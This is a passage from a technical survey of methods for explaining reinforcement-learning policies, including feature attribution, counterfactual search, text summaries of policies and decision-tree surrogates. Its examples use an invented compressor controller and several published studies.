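In the invented controller, the second compressor is off at a demand of 8 and a pressure of 7.5 bar. If "on" counts as 1, "off" counts as 0, and the background states are spread evenly over the range, the average output is 0.25. Setting the demand to 8 first raises the average to 0.5, because half the background pressures are below 7 bar. Setting the pressure to 7.5 bar then lowers it to 0. In the other order, setting the pressure lowers the average from 0.25 to 0, and setting the demand then changes nothing. The score for demand is the average of +0.25 and 0, which is +0.125. The score for pressure is the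 average of −0.5 and −0.25, which is −0.375.

At 7.5 bar, no change in demand alters the controller's action, but an operator might misread the positive score as a sign that demand is moving the controller towards "on". The score reflects the controller's actions at other pressures in the background states. If those states had come from a log in which the tank never fell below 7 bar, both scores would be zero for the same controller and the same state.

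*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers SHAP and other methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the background average, and which score each input separately when the model is a sum of separate effects. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, it contains a model with any chosen behaviour near a state and any chosen score there. This is possible because changing a model far from the state can change the background average, and therefore the score, without changing the model's behaviour near the state. So without further assumptions, the score alone is no better than guessing at whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when an input changes a little. The gradient does show this, if the change is small enough.

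This is a worst-case result and might not hold for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets, and found that SHAP still performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods did better on simple tables, but not on images. The researchers advise deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model many times. They didn't test a control policy, but the advice applies to one too. An operator who wants to know when a compressor starts would therefore run a sweep.

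Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 background states and computed SHAP scores for 120 test states. For the controller with three forecasts and three compressors, which has seven inputs, an exact calculation would take nearly 16 million queries, so testers often use an approximation. The scores measured each input's contribution to the compressors' combined output. A change of input that shifts load from one compressor to another without altering the total therefore scores zero, even though the operator would see one compressor stop and another start.

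SHAP and the gradients mostly agreed, ranking pressure first and usually the first forecast second. For the controller with three forecasts, however, SHAP gave the current level of compressor 1 more weight than the first forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above all the compressor levels. Both rankings can be correct, because gradients measure a local slope and SHAP measures a difference from the background. Bezold and colleagues treat the general agreement as strong evidence that pressure and forecasts govern the policy. But both methods were applied to randomly generated states, so any distortion from unrealistic combinations would affect both. Sweeping the compressor levels would have been the direct way to settle the disagreement, but the team did not do this.

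The team also scored a version of the same controller after only five rounds of training. The level of compressor 1 ranked highest, ahead of pressure and forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that such scores are meaningful only once the agent has learned plausible control. But the ranking is meant to describe the agent, and they judge it by how the plant works. A barely trained network may really respond most to compressor 1, in which case the ranking is correct and gives the operator good reason not to use that network. If testers accept plausible rankings as evidence and blame implausible ones on poor training, the method can never show that an agent is flawed. SHAP also placed compressor 1 unexpectedly high in the trained controller. This may be a coincidence, but a sweep of that input would be an easy check.

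### Is the controller predictable?

Bezold and colleagues conclude from their sweeps that the policy "acts sensibly and predictably". The curves support "sensibly", at least for the states in the sweep. Predictability needs a different test, in which someone reads the thresholds off the curves, uses them to predict when each compressor starts in a rollout they have not seen, and counts the correct predictions. The team could have done this with their day of factory data, which included the controller's full schedule for each compressor. The energy saving they report comes from that same day, but it measures performance rather than predictability, and they leave a longer evaluation to later work.

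The network's memory component is a more serious obstacle. Bezold and colleagues call the policy Markovian, which would mean that the action depends only on the current state. But a static sweep requires setting the memory to some value, and they do not report which value they used.

PyTorch's documentation page *Recurrent state lifecycle* describes a common convention in which the memory is zero at the start of an episode and carries forward from there. If the team reset the memory before each query, their curves describe the controller just after start-up. A controller that decides every 5 seconds has updated its memory 17,280 times after a day. If they instead let the memory carry over from one point of the sweep to the next, the curves could depend on whether demand was rising or falling. It is therefore unclear how far the curves apply to a controller in the middle of a shift. Repeating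 the sweep with memories saved from several moments of real rollouts would show whether the thresholds move.

### Searching outwards from one decision

When an agent has just done something odd, the operator may want to know how close it was to doing something else. For deterministic policies, the operator can find this out using Elashkin and Grumberg's systematic state editing, described earlier.

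The user first decides what the factors of a state are and marks each one as numerical, like a position, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states is then

d(s, s′) = Σ |x_j − x′_j| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

States one step apart are neighbours. The robustness region of a decision contains every state the search can reach from the starting state by moving between neighbours without the action changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states in which the action is different.

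To find both, the search works outwards in layers:

1. Query the policy in the starting state and note its action.
2. Put the neighbours of that state in a queue.
3. Take the next state from the queue and query it. If the action is the same, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue. If the action differs, record a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
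4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The search queries near states before far ones, so it finds the closest counterfactuals first. A small piece of the compressor controller's map shows how this works. The search starts at a demand of 6 and 6.9 bar, and each step changes demand by 1 unit or pressure by 0.1 bar. The controller has a fault that makes it also run the second compressor at a demand of 4 and 7.1 bar. The numbers give each queried state's distance from the start.

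| Pressure | Demand 4 | Demand 5 | Demand 6 | Demand 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 bar | on (fault) | off | off | off |
| 7.0 bar | off | off | off (1) | off (2) |
| 6.9 bar | off | off (1) | on (start) | on (1) |
| 6.8 bar | off | off (2) | on (1) | on (2) |

The search queries eight of the sixteen states. The region contains the four "on" states around the start. The two minimal counterfactuals, each one step away, are lowering the demand to 5 and raising the pressure to 7.0 bar. The search never reaches the fault in the top-left corner because it stops at the "off" states in between.

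Elashkin and Grumberg tried the search on a taxi game with a five-by-five grid, a passenger to collect and four possible destinations. They compared an untrained agent, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one. In one state the taxi stood where the passenger was waiting. The untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region held nine loosely related states. Both trained agents picked the passenger up, with regions of three states that differed only in the destination. That is what a good policy should do, since the destination has no bearing on whether the passenger is there. (The missing fourth destination is presumably the passenger's own location, where there would be no trip to make.)

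In another state, the taxi had to drive to the passenger. The half-trained agent went the wrong way, and any single change to the state altered its action, so its region contained only that state. The nearly optimal agent went the right way, and its region covered 125 of the game's 500 states. A region's size therefore means little until someone who knows the task judges how large it should be.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude from these cases that training shrinks the regions of precise actions such as pick-ups and widens those of driving actions. The evidence for shrinking is weak, because the nine-state region belonged to a different action, driving north, and the pick-up region was the same size halfway through training as at the end.

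They also looked at an agent that walks to a goal in an empty room. In one state, the decision to move forward held across a corridor of 16 states. In another, it held in only two, which they read as a sign of brittleness. The search can flag such a state, but it records only that the action changes, not whether the new action is worse. It also does not check that the changed states can occur. In the taxi game, 96 of the 500 states are unreachable, and a region may include some of them.

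The main practical limit is the number of states to query. An exact search visits the whole region, which can be enormous when the policy ignores many factors. Elashkin and Grumberg describe a shorter search that stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals. In the compressor example, it would need five queries instead of eight. With 38 numerical factors, though, there are up to 77 states within one step of the start, 2,965 within two, and about 1.5 million within four.

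### Counterfactuals for a bike-sharing policy

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studies a policy with 38 inputs. The agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing system. Its inputs include the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. It chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. The reward penalises shortages heavily and transfers slightly.

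The team chose 100 of the 306 states the agent had encountered, favouring those where the best and worst actions differed most. For each, they used four methods to look for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. One method trains a generative model on 500,000 examples and uses it to turn a state into one that leads to another action. The other three search through states that the simulation can produce. A tree search and an evolutionary search work forwards from the current state, while a second evolutionary search goes back a few steps and explores how events could have gone differently.

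All four found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. They differed in speed and in what they found:

| Method | Time per counterfactual | Share of inputs changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| Tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search, forwards | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search, from the past | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

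The generative model also needed about 16 hours of training beforehand. Nearly a fifth of its states broke one of three basic rules, such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. The searches' states all followed these rules because they came from the simulator. This requires more than black-box access to the policy. Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the simulation so that they could restart it from any intermediate state.

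None of the methods locates the boundary precisely. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 inputs on average, so the operator has to guess which of the 12 changed the action. A tester could narrow this down by restoring the original values one at a time and keeping each restoration that preserves the new action, although the resulting state might no longer be one that the simulator can produce.

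The study also counted any change of action as a counterfactual. The agent chooses from five sources, five destinations and ten quantities, so sending seven bikes instead of six between the same stations would qualify. That is unlikely to help an operator who asks why the agent emptied a station. Searching for a specific alternative, such as leaving the station alone, would answer the question better, but it would probably take longer and succeed less often. Gajcin and colleagues did not test any of this with users and name user studies as a next step.

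## Stating in words when the agent acts

A heat map covers only two inputs at a time and a counterfactual only one decision, so someone watching a control panel would often rather have a sentence such as "the second compressor runs when demand is high and pressure is low". *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented a method that writes such sentences from a record of what an agent did. It answers the questions "When do you do X?", "What will you do when Y?" and "Why didn't you do X?". Hayes and Shah designed the method for robots that work alongside people and applied it to several kinds of controller, including one trained by deep reinforcement learning.

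### From a log to a sentence

The method answers a "when" question in five steps:

1. Log the states the agent meets and the actions it chooses.
2. Sort the states by the action the agent takes most often in each. Those where that action is X are the target states.
3. Convert each state into a list of true-or-false values, one for each predicate, such as "demand is high".
4. Find the shortest logical formula that is true of the target states and false of the others.
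5. Put the formula into a sentence template, such as "I do X when …".

Step 4 removes conditions that make no difference. Hayes and Shah illustrate it with two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose the agent acts when C1 is true and C2 is false, and also when both are false. Then

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2) = not C2,

because the agent acts whenever C2 is false, whatever the value of C1.

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm does this for any number of predicates. It writes each target state as a row of digits, 1 for true and 0 for false, so the two cases above become 10 and 00. It merges any two rows that differ in a single digit and puts a dash in its place, which gives –0 here. It repeats this on the merged rows until nothing more will merge, then picks the smallest set of patterns that covers every target state.

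To answer a "what" question, the method collects the logged states in which Y is true and reports what the agent did in them. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to teams of robots. In their rescue simulation, listing every action gave a vague answer: when a drone detects a victim, it can rescue the victim, move or wait. They therefore report only the most frequent relevant action, rescuing the victim.

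However, the most frequent action depends on the log. On the quiet night described earlier, the second compressor ran in 80% of the minutes when demand was above 5. On the busy morning, it ran in 50% of such minutes. The question "What will you do when demand is high?" therefore has a clear answer if we use the first log but not if we use the second, even though the controller is the same.

To answer the question "why not X?", Boggess and colleagues look for the shortest formula that is true of the current state and false of every state in which the agent does X. Suppose demand is 4, pressure is 7.5 bar, and the operator asks why the second compressor is off. The agent runs it only when demand is high and pressure is low, so "because demand is low" and "because pressure is high" are equally short, and the algorithm may return either. An operator given the first answer may expect the compressor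 to start when demand rises to 8, but it will stay off because pressure is still high. The answer gives one difference between this state and the "on" states, and removing it may not change the action. A counterfactual search would avoid this mistake because it queries the policy in the changed state.

### Overstatement and understatement

Hayes and Shah's method generated descriptions of a neural cart-pole controller, which keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They compared these descriptions with an expert's. Such a description overstates if it predicts an action in states where the agent doesn't take it (false positives), and understates if it fails to predict the action in states where the agent does take it (false negatives).

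Fidelity does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. If we spread states evenly over the compressor controller's range, the descriptions "on when demand is high" and "never on" both have a fidelity of 75%. The errors of "on when demand is high" are all false positives, so the operator sometimes waits for a compressor that does not start, and may suspect a fault. The errors of "never on" are all false negatives, so a machine that the operator believed idle may start while someone is working on it.

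### Combinations missing from the log

A description can also be right about every state in the log and wrong elsewhere. Suppose that demand in the factory rises slowly, so the tank has always dropped below 7 bar by the time demand passes 5. The log then contains only three of the four combinations:

| Demand is high | Pressure is high | Digits | Second compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 00 | Off |
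| No | Yes | 01 | Off |
| Yes | No | 10 | On |
| Yes | Yes | 11 | Never sampled |

If the algorithm can treat the missing combination as either "on" or "off", it uses whichever gives the shorter formula. It merges 10 with 11 to get 1–, which gives the rule "on when demand is high". This rule has perfect fidelity on the log but is wrong about the missing combination, since the controller leaves the second compressor off when the tank is full. If the algorithm must count unseen combinations as "off", it cannot merge the two rows and returns the correct rule, "on when demand is high and pressure is low".

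Hayes and Shah's algorithm and Boggess and colleagues' version both give the minimiser one list of combinations that should come out true and another of those that should come out false. Unseen combinations are on neither list, and their treatment depends on the software, which Hayes and Shah do not name. The blog post *Minimizing boolean expressions* describes a Python module, qm, that accepts lists of true, false and "don't care" combinations. It infers the third list from the other two, so it would treat every unseen combination as "don't care". BinPy, also a Python library, treats any combination as false unless the user lists it as true or "don't care". One example in its source code has the same structure as the compressor problem, with the fourth combination marked "don't care", and it returns the short, overstated rule. The most natural reading of the published algorithm is that it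 treats unseen combinations as "don't care", since it supplies a list of false combinations and no "don't care" list.

Counting them as "off" is no safer in general. A controller that ignored pressure would have produced the same log, and the short rule would be correct for that controller. The tester therefore cannot tell the two controllers apart from the log, but can do so with a single query. Given a demand of 8 and a pressure of 7.5 bar, the policy returns "off".

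With more predicates, testers cannot query every gap. Twenty predicates have 1,048,576 combinations, and a log of 10,000 steps contains at most 1% of them. Many of the rest are impossible (a car cannot be in lane 1 and lane 2 at once, for example), so it doesn't matter whether the rule covers them. But the rule may be wrong about combinations that are possible and have not happened yet, so a careful tester would list those separately and query the ones that the rule covers.

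Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) address a similar gap for questions about the order of events in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. The method builds a model from logged transitions and checks whether any path through it follows the requested order. If none does, the order may still be possible but missing from the log, so the method starts new rollouts from the logged states that have followed the request furthest, taking the least-sampled ones first. It reports that the order is infeasible, and explains why, only if these rollouts also fail. The method needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state, and its conclusion is less certain when the extra rollouts are few or short.

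### What the predicates can express

So far, the predicates have matched the controller's thresholds. Suppose instead that high demand meant above 7 and high pressure meant above 6.5 bar. The controller still switches at a demand of 5 and a pressure of 7 bar, so "on" now occurs in all four combinations of the predicates. The only formula that covers every "on" state is "always", which is wrong in three quarters of an evenly spread sample. The tester could instead assign each combination its most frequent action, so that only high demand with low pressure counts as "on". This rule never predicts "on" when the second compressor is off, but it misses 70% of the states in which it runs.

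Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, ran into this problem when they tried Hayes and Shah's method on standard test environments, dividing each input into "high" and "low". In cart-pole, and in a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the actions occurred in every combination of high and low inputs, so the method produced no explanation. In a simulated moon landing, it produced an average of 57 conditions, which matched the agent's action in only 43% of logged states. Hayes and Shah did describe a cart-pole controller using predicates chosen by hand, which suggests that the choice of predicates can decide whether the method works.

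Adding predicates makes finer distinctions possible, but the cost of exact minimisation grows exponentially. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, report that it takes 60 to 120 seconds with only 10 predicates. Their alternative accepts an inexact description. It chooses a set of predicates, with xⱼ = 1 if predicate j is in the set and 0 if not, so as to minimise

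Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every target state i.

Here cⱼ is the penalty for using predicate j, for example the length of its wording, and uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true in target state i. The constraint ensures that the description covers every target state. The second term adds a further large penalty L whenever a chosen predicate j is also true in a state k that the description should leave out (vₖⱼ = 1). This method could choose from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds.

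Tabrez and colleagues tested their method in computer simulations of a burning building, where it advised a simulated person on how to get out. In one example, two spots in the central hallway were on fire, and no combination of predicates picked out just those spots. Exact minimisation would have failed, while their method described the whole hallway as being on fire. This overstatement is harmless in an evacuation as long as it leaves a good route open. But a similar overstatement would mislead an operator who has to predict an agent's next action, so the penalised states would have to be the ones in which the agent does something else.

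Terra and colleagues tried to set thresholds automatically. They fitted a small decision tree for each input to predict the agent's action from that input alone, and used the tree's split points as thresholds. For the compressor controller, this should find 5 and 7. Using these trees instead of splitting at the median raised fidelity from 67% to 78% in a simulation of mobile-network antennas and from 68% to 82% for the hill-climbing car. Because each tree receives only one input, the method could still miss a threshold that depends on another input.

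Automatic thresholds can also change what the words mean. Terra and colleagues give the example of an engineer who calls a signal-to-noise ratio "high" above 13 decibels, while a threshold of 10 better separates the agent's actions in the data. A sentence based on the 10-decibel threshold describes the agent more accurately, but the engineer will misread it unless it includes the number.

### Testing the sentences as rules

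To avoid the "always" problem, Terra and colleagues replaced exact minimisation with a summary of the agent's most frequent situations. A language model turns the operator's question into a database query, which retrieves the logged states where the agent took the action the operator asked about. The program converts the readings in those states into levels such as "low" and "medium" and groups similar states into clusters. In each cluster it keeps the most common combinations of levels, for instance enough to cover 70% of the states, and reports the predicates that have the same value in all of them. It then joins the clusters' conditions with "or" to form the answer. The program uses a fixed template for the final text because the language models they tried for this step left out some of the data.

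The summary looks only at states where the agent took that action, so the same condition can appear under two actions. To turn the text into rules that predict a single action, the team gave each pairing of a condition c and an action a the weight

w(c, a) = N(c, a) / N(c),

where N(c) is the number of logged states that meet the condition and N(c, a) is the number of those in which the agent took the action. In a new state, the rules add up the weights of all matching conditions for each action and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, they use the nearest one. Sentences become testable this way, because a program can compare the rules' choices with the agent's or let the rules control the system.

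With two levels per input, the rules matched the agent in 73% of logged cart-pole states. But when they controlled the cart, they averaged only 17% of the best score in that environment, because a few wrong pushes at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. Finer levels generally helped, raising average fidelity across all four environments from 75% with two levels to 80% with five, while the number of conditions grew from about 15 to 20. For the hill-climbing car, fidelity was 92% with five levels, and the car reached the top in some episodes when the rules controlled it.

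The industrial test simulated seven base stations serving 10,000 users. The agent could tilt each antenna up or down by one degree or leave it alone.

| Controller | Fidelity to the agent | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72% | 0.527 |
| Terra and colleagues, two levels | 70% | 0.544 |
| Terra and colleagues, six levels | 79% | 0.497 |
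| Terra and colleagues, six levels, thresholds tuned for fidelity | 80% | 0.505 |

The rules that matched the agent least well came closest to its reward. Among the driving agents' decision trees described earlier, too, the closest copy did not perform best. An operator who has to anticipate the agent needs the six-level rules, which match it best, but even those are wrong about one decision in five. They are also hard to use from memory because they have about 20 conditions, each of which may involve five different readings.

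These fidelity figures are probably optimistic for new situations. Terra and colleagues used the same 10,000 or so logged steps to generate the explanations, tune the thresholds and measure fidelity. An overstated rule like "on when demand is high" would score 100% if the log lacked the combination of conditions in which it fails. Running the rules in the environment is a tougher test, since their mistakes lead to new states. But it measures reward rather than agreement with the agent, and the ten test episodes reused random seeds from the log, so they began in states the log already covered. Comparing the rules with the agent on fresh rollouts would be a simple improvement.

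### Questions about several agents

In a team, each robot's action may depend on what the others observe, so the number of predicates is multiplied by the number of robots. Three robots with six predicates each give 18. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method directly to their search-and-rescue simulation. The method answered a "when" question for three robots in under a tenth of a second, but with four robots it had not finished after an hour.

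Some of the short answers were also poor. According to one answer from the direct method, the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer left out that the drone needs a ground robot's help.

Boggess and colleagues fixed both problems with a filter based on knowledge of the task. For a question about the rescue, the filter keeps only the robots that can take part and the predicates about the victim. It counts a state as a target only if the required partners act together there. With the filter, the method answered a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots in about four seconds.

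They then gave 116 people filtered and unfiltered explanations and asked questions such as whether a robot would rescue the victim in a new map. People answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, guessing would also score about 2.3, so the unfiltered explanations may not have helped.

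The filter can mislead an operator because its cooperation requirement comes from the person who set it up, not from the log. If a badly trained drone kept attempting the rescue alone, those attempts would not count as rescues, and the explanation would still describe proper teamwork. The filtered answers therefore explain well how the task works when the robots do it correctly. To find out whether they do, the tester should also run the query without the cooperation requirement.

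### Answering with video clips

A sentence about when the agent acts leaves out what happens next. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) keeps the predicates but answers each question with recordings of the agent. An earlier version, *ASQ-IT* (2023), had the same basic design. The user fills in drop-down menus that describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between, and the program searches a library of rollouts for matches. ASQ-IT only needs to run the agent in a simulator, whereas Hayes and Shah's system learned from demonstrations annotated by programmers, which required access to the agent's code.

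The program translates the menu choices into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In a driving simulation, a user might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4. The formula is

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F G(lane 4),

where F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The program reads the log forwards until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then backwards to find the start. It reads each rollout at most twice, so long logs are not a problem.

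Amitai and colleagues developed the menus by trial and error. When people could type questions freely, they wrote requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which are too vague to search for. The menus for the driving simulation still allow 30,000 queries. In a test with 40 online participants who had no training in logic, about 90% answered correctly on four of six multiple-choice questions about what queries mean, where guessing would score 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

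A second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and guessed its trigger. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the other five. Those five had started better, because four of them included the right trigger among their guesses, but three of the four replaced it with a vaguer answer. They complained that they could not retrieve the clips they needed to check their ideas. The groups are too small to show how large the advantage is, and one of the researchers interviewed every participant. But the result fits the purpose of ASQ-IT,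 which lets people look for evidence against a guess.

The tool was also well suited to this fault because its menus already included both parts of the trigger. Participants asked for control over speed and distance, which the menus lacked. A fault that depended on either would have been harder to find.

Users can also mislead themselves by specifying too much. One participant set an end state to see whether the agent could reach it, and the researchers had to explain that the system shows only clips in which the agent does reach it. If an operator of the compressors asks for clips that start with high demand and end with the second compressor on, every clip will show that compressor starting, even if the controller rarely starts it. To learn what the controller usually does, the operator should specify only the start and count the outcomes.

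## Fitting a simpler model that copies the policy

Instead of writing sentences about the agent, a tester can fit a surrogate model, usually a decision tree, directly to its choices. The operator can read the tree, follow it to a prediction, or let it run the plant. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect states, from rollouts or from a made-up sample.
2. Put each state to the policy and label it with the action the policy chooses.
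3. Fit a readable model that predicts the label from the state.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh states that played no part in the fitting.
5. Let the model control the agent in the environment and compare its return with the policy's.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-no tests, each on one input, and ends in a leaf that gives an action. CART, the usual fitting algorithm, tries every threshold on every input and keeps the one that separates the actions best. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group of states is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with action k. If we spread states evenly over the compressor controller's range, the second compressor is on in a quarter of them, so the impurity is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. A split at 7 bar produces one group that is all "off" (impurity 0) and one that is half "on" (0.5), for an average of 0.25. Only a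 split at a demand of 5 reduces the average impurity as much. Splitting the mixed group at that demand separates the actions completely, and the resulting three-leaf tree is exactly the controller's rule.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether fitting recovers a known rule. They wrote a rule for the hill-climbing car by hand, recorded the actions it produced, and fitted a decision tree of depth 3, which checks at most three conditions per decision. The tree reproduced the rule, except that it had to express "speed is exactly zero" as two thresholds about a hundred-thousandth apart. Trees of the same depth also matched the returns of trained networks on the hill-climbing car and cart-pole. No tree shallow enough to read came close to matching those returns on the harder task of swinging a pendulum upright.

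One leaf of the tree fitted to the car's network gave the action "no acceleration". Engelhardt and colleagues point out that changing this action to "left" allows a much simpler tree with nearly the same return. The simpler tree would predict the network's actions less accurately, though, because the network usually did not accelerate in the states that reach that leaf.

### Asking the network for more data

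The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a classification network into a tree. Ordinary fitting runs short of data near the bottom of a tree because each split divides the examples: 1,000 examples leave about 60 per leaf after four levels. But a network can label as many new examples as the tester wants. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 before each split, and makes up the missing ones by drawing random values that satisfy every condition on the path so far. It next expands the node n with the highest

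reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

which is the share of all examples that reach the node and get the wrong label there.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks that classified heart patients, voting records and DNA sequences. Trees with at most 15 questions matched their network's classification in 85.7% to 95.9% of cases. The heart-disease tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm fitted directly to the patient records.

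TREPAN draws the value of each input variable separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur. Copying a controller raises another problem because its output in one state, unlike a classifier's, affects which state comes next.

### Why a copy drifts

Suppose a tester fits a decision tree to the compressor controller's own rollouts, in which pressure never fell below 6.4 bar. When the tree is put in control, it wrongly leaves the second compressor off, and pressure drops to 6.3 bar. The rollouts contain no such state, so the tree must extrapolate from higher pressures, and each new mistake takes it further from the states it was fitted to.

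Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copy that errs with probability ε in the states the original policy visits can make up to T²ε errors over T steps when it is in control, instead of Tε. With a 2% error rate and 30 steps, that is up to 18 errors instead of 0.6, though the same figures give about 6.5 errors in an example they cite from sequence prediction.

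Drift matters when the tree replaces the policy, or when an operator runs the tree in a simulator to look half an hour ahead. It does not affect predictions of the real agent made one step at a time, because the real policy keeps the system in states like those the tree was fitted to.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the copy make its mistakes while there is still time to correct them:

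1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a tree.
2. Let the tree take control and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the policy what it would have done in those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

In the compressor example, step 2 brings the tank to 6.3 bar, and step 3 provides the controller's action at that pressure. DAgger needs an environment where the tree can fail safely, but it needs only black-box access to the policy.

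### Weighting the costly mistakes

DAgger with a plain count of errors treats every disagreement alike, so the tree uses up leaves on states where either action would do. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It keeps DAgger's loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data so that a state's chance of selection is proportional to

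w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

This weight is nearly the same as the importance measure that testers use to pick moments from logs, but it uses V(s), the return expected if the policy acts as usual, instead of the value of the best action. It measures how much the expected return drops if the agent takes the worst possible action instead of acting as usual. Suppose the expected return with a full tank and low demand is −10 after "off" and −10.5 after "on". At 6.1 bar and high demand, it is −20 after "on" and −70 after "off". The weights are 0.5 and 50, so VIPER picks the low-pressure state 100 times as often.

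The formula needs value estimates as well as actions, so the buyer of a sealed controller could run DAgger but not VIPER. For policies without value estimates, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The buyer can estimate those probabilities for a stochastic policy by querying it repeatedly, but the weight depends on the least likely action. If that action has a probability of one in 10,000, it will probably not appear in 100 queries.

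In the Atari game Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes (counting both questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

These comparisons measure how well a model plays, which can be very different from how well it predicts the agent. In an example from Bastani and colleagues' theoretical analysis, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect a reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. The rule "always go left" agrees with the policy at every step but one and earns nothing, while "always go right" earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.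 VIPER's weighted loss favours "always go right", but "always go left" would be much more useful to an operator who has to anticipate the agent.

### Averages that hide a rare action

Unweighted fidelity has a weakness too, because a constant guess can score well on it, as one did on the quiet night. If the second compressor is on in only 1% of states, a model that always predicts "off" scores 99%. The invented figures below compare that model with a small tree on 10,000 test states.

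| | Always "off" | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| States where the controller chose "on" | 100 | 100 |
| Correct predictions of "on" | 0 | 80 |
| False predictions of "on" | 0 | 70 |
| Fidelity | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Recall for "on" | 0% | 80% |
| Precision for "on" | undefined | 53% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |

Recall is the share of the controller's "on" states that the model predicts. Precision is the share of the model's "on" predictions that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages recall over all the actions, so common and rare actions count equally. An operator relying on the tree would be surprised by one "on" state in five, and nearly half of the tree's "on" predictions would be false alarms. Yet the tree's fidelity is close to that of a model that is useless for this purpose.

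For agents with many actions, a confusion matrix tabulates the agent's actions against the model's and shows which ones the model mixes up. Rare actions require large test sets. A sample of 1,000 states would contain about ten with the second compressor on, and each would shift recall by ten percentage points.

### The size of a faithful copy

A tree that copies the compressor controller needs only three leaves because the controller's boundaries run parallel to the chart's axes. If the controller instead had a single boundary running diagonally from corner to corner, the tree would have to approximate it with a staircase. Reaching 99% fidelity over evenly spread states would take 25 steps, or about 50 leaves, and reaching 99.9% would take about 500 leaves.

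A model that can combine inputs in one question avoids the staircase. Engelhardt and colleagues fitted a tree of this kind to a cart-pole agent and got a perfect score from a single question: push left if

2.788x − 1.843v + 41.16θ + 1.870ω < −0.0080,

and otherwise push right. Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rotation speed. It is a very small model, but few people could apply it while watching the cart.

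Better inputs also raise fidelity. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* fitted trees to the policies of drones that search for targets as a team. Fidelity was 78.2% when the inputs were raw positions, velocities and sensor readings, and 97.9% when they were drawn from 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. But the trees were still large, with about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

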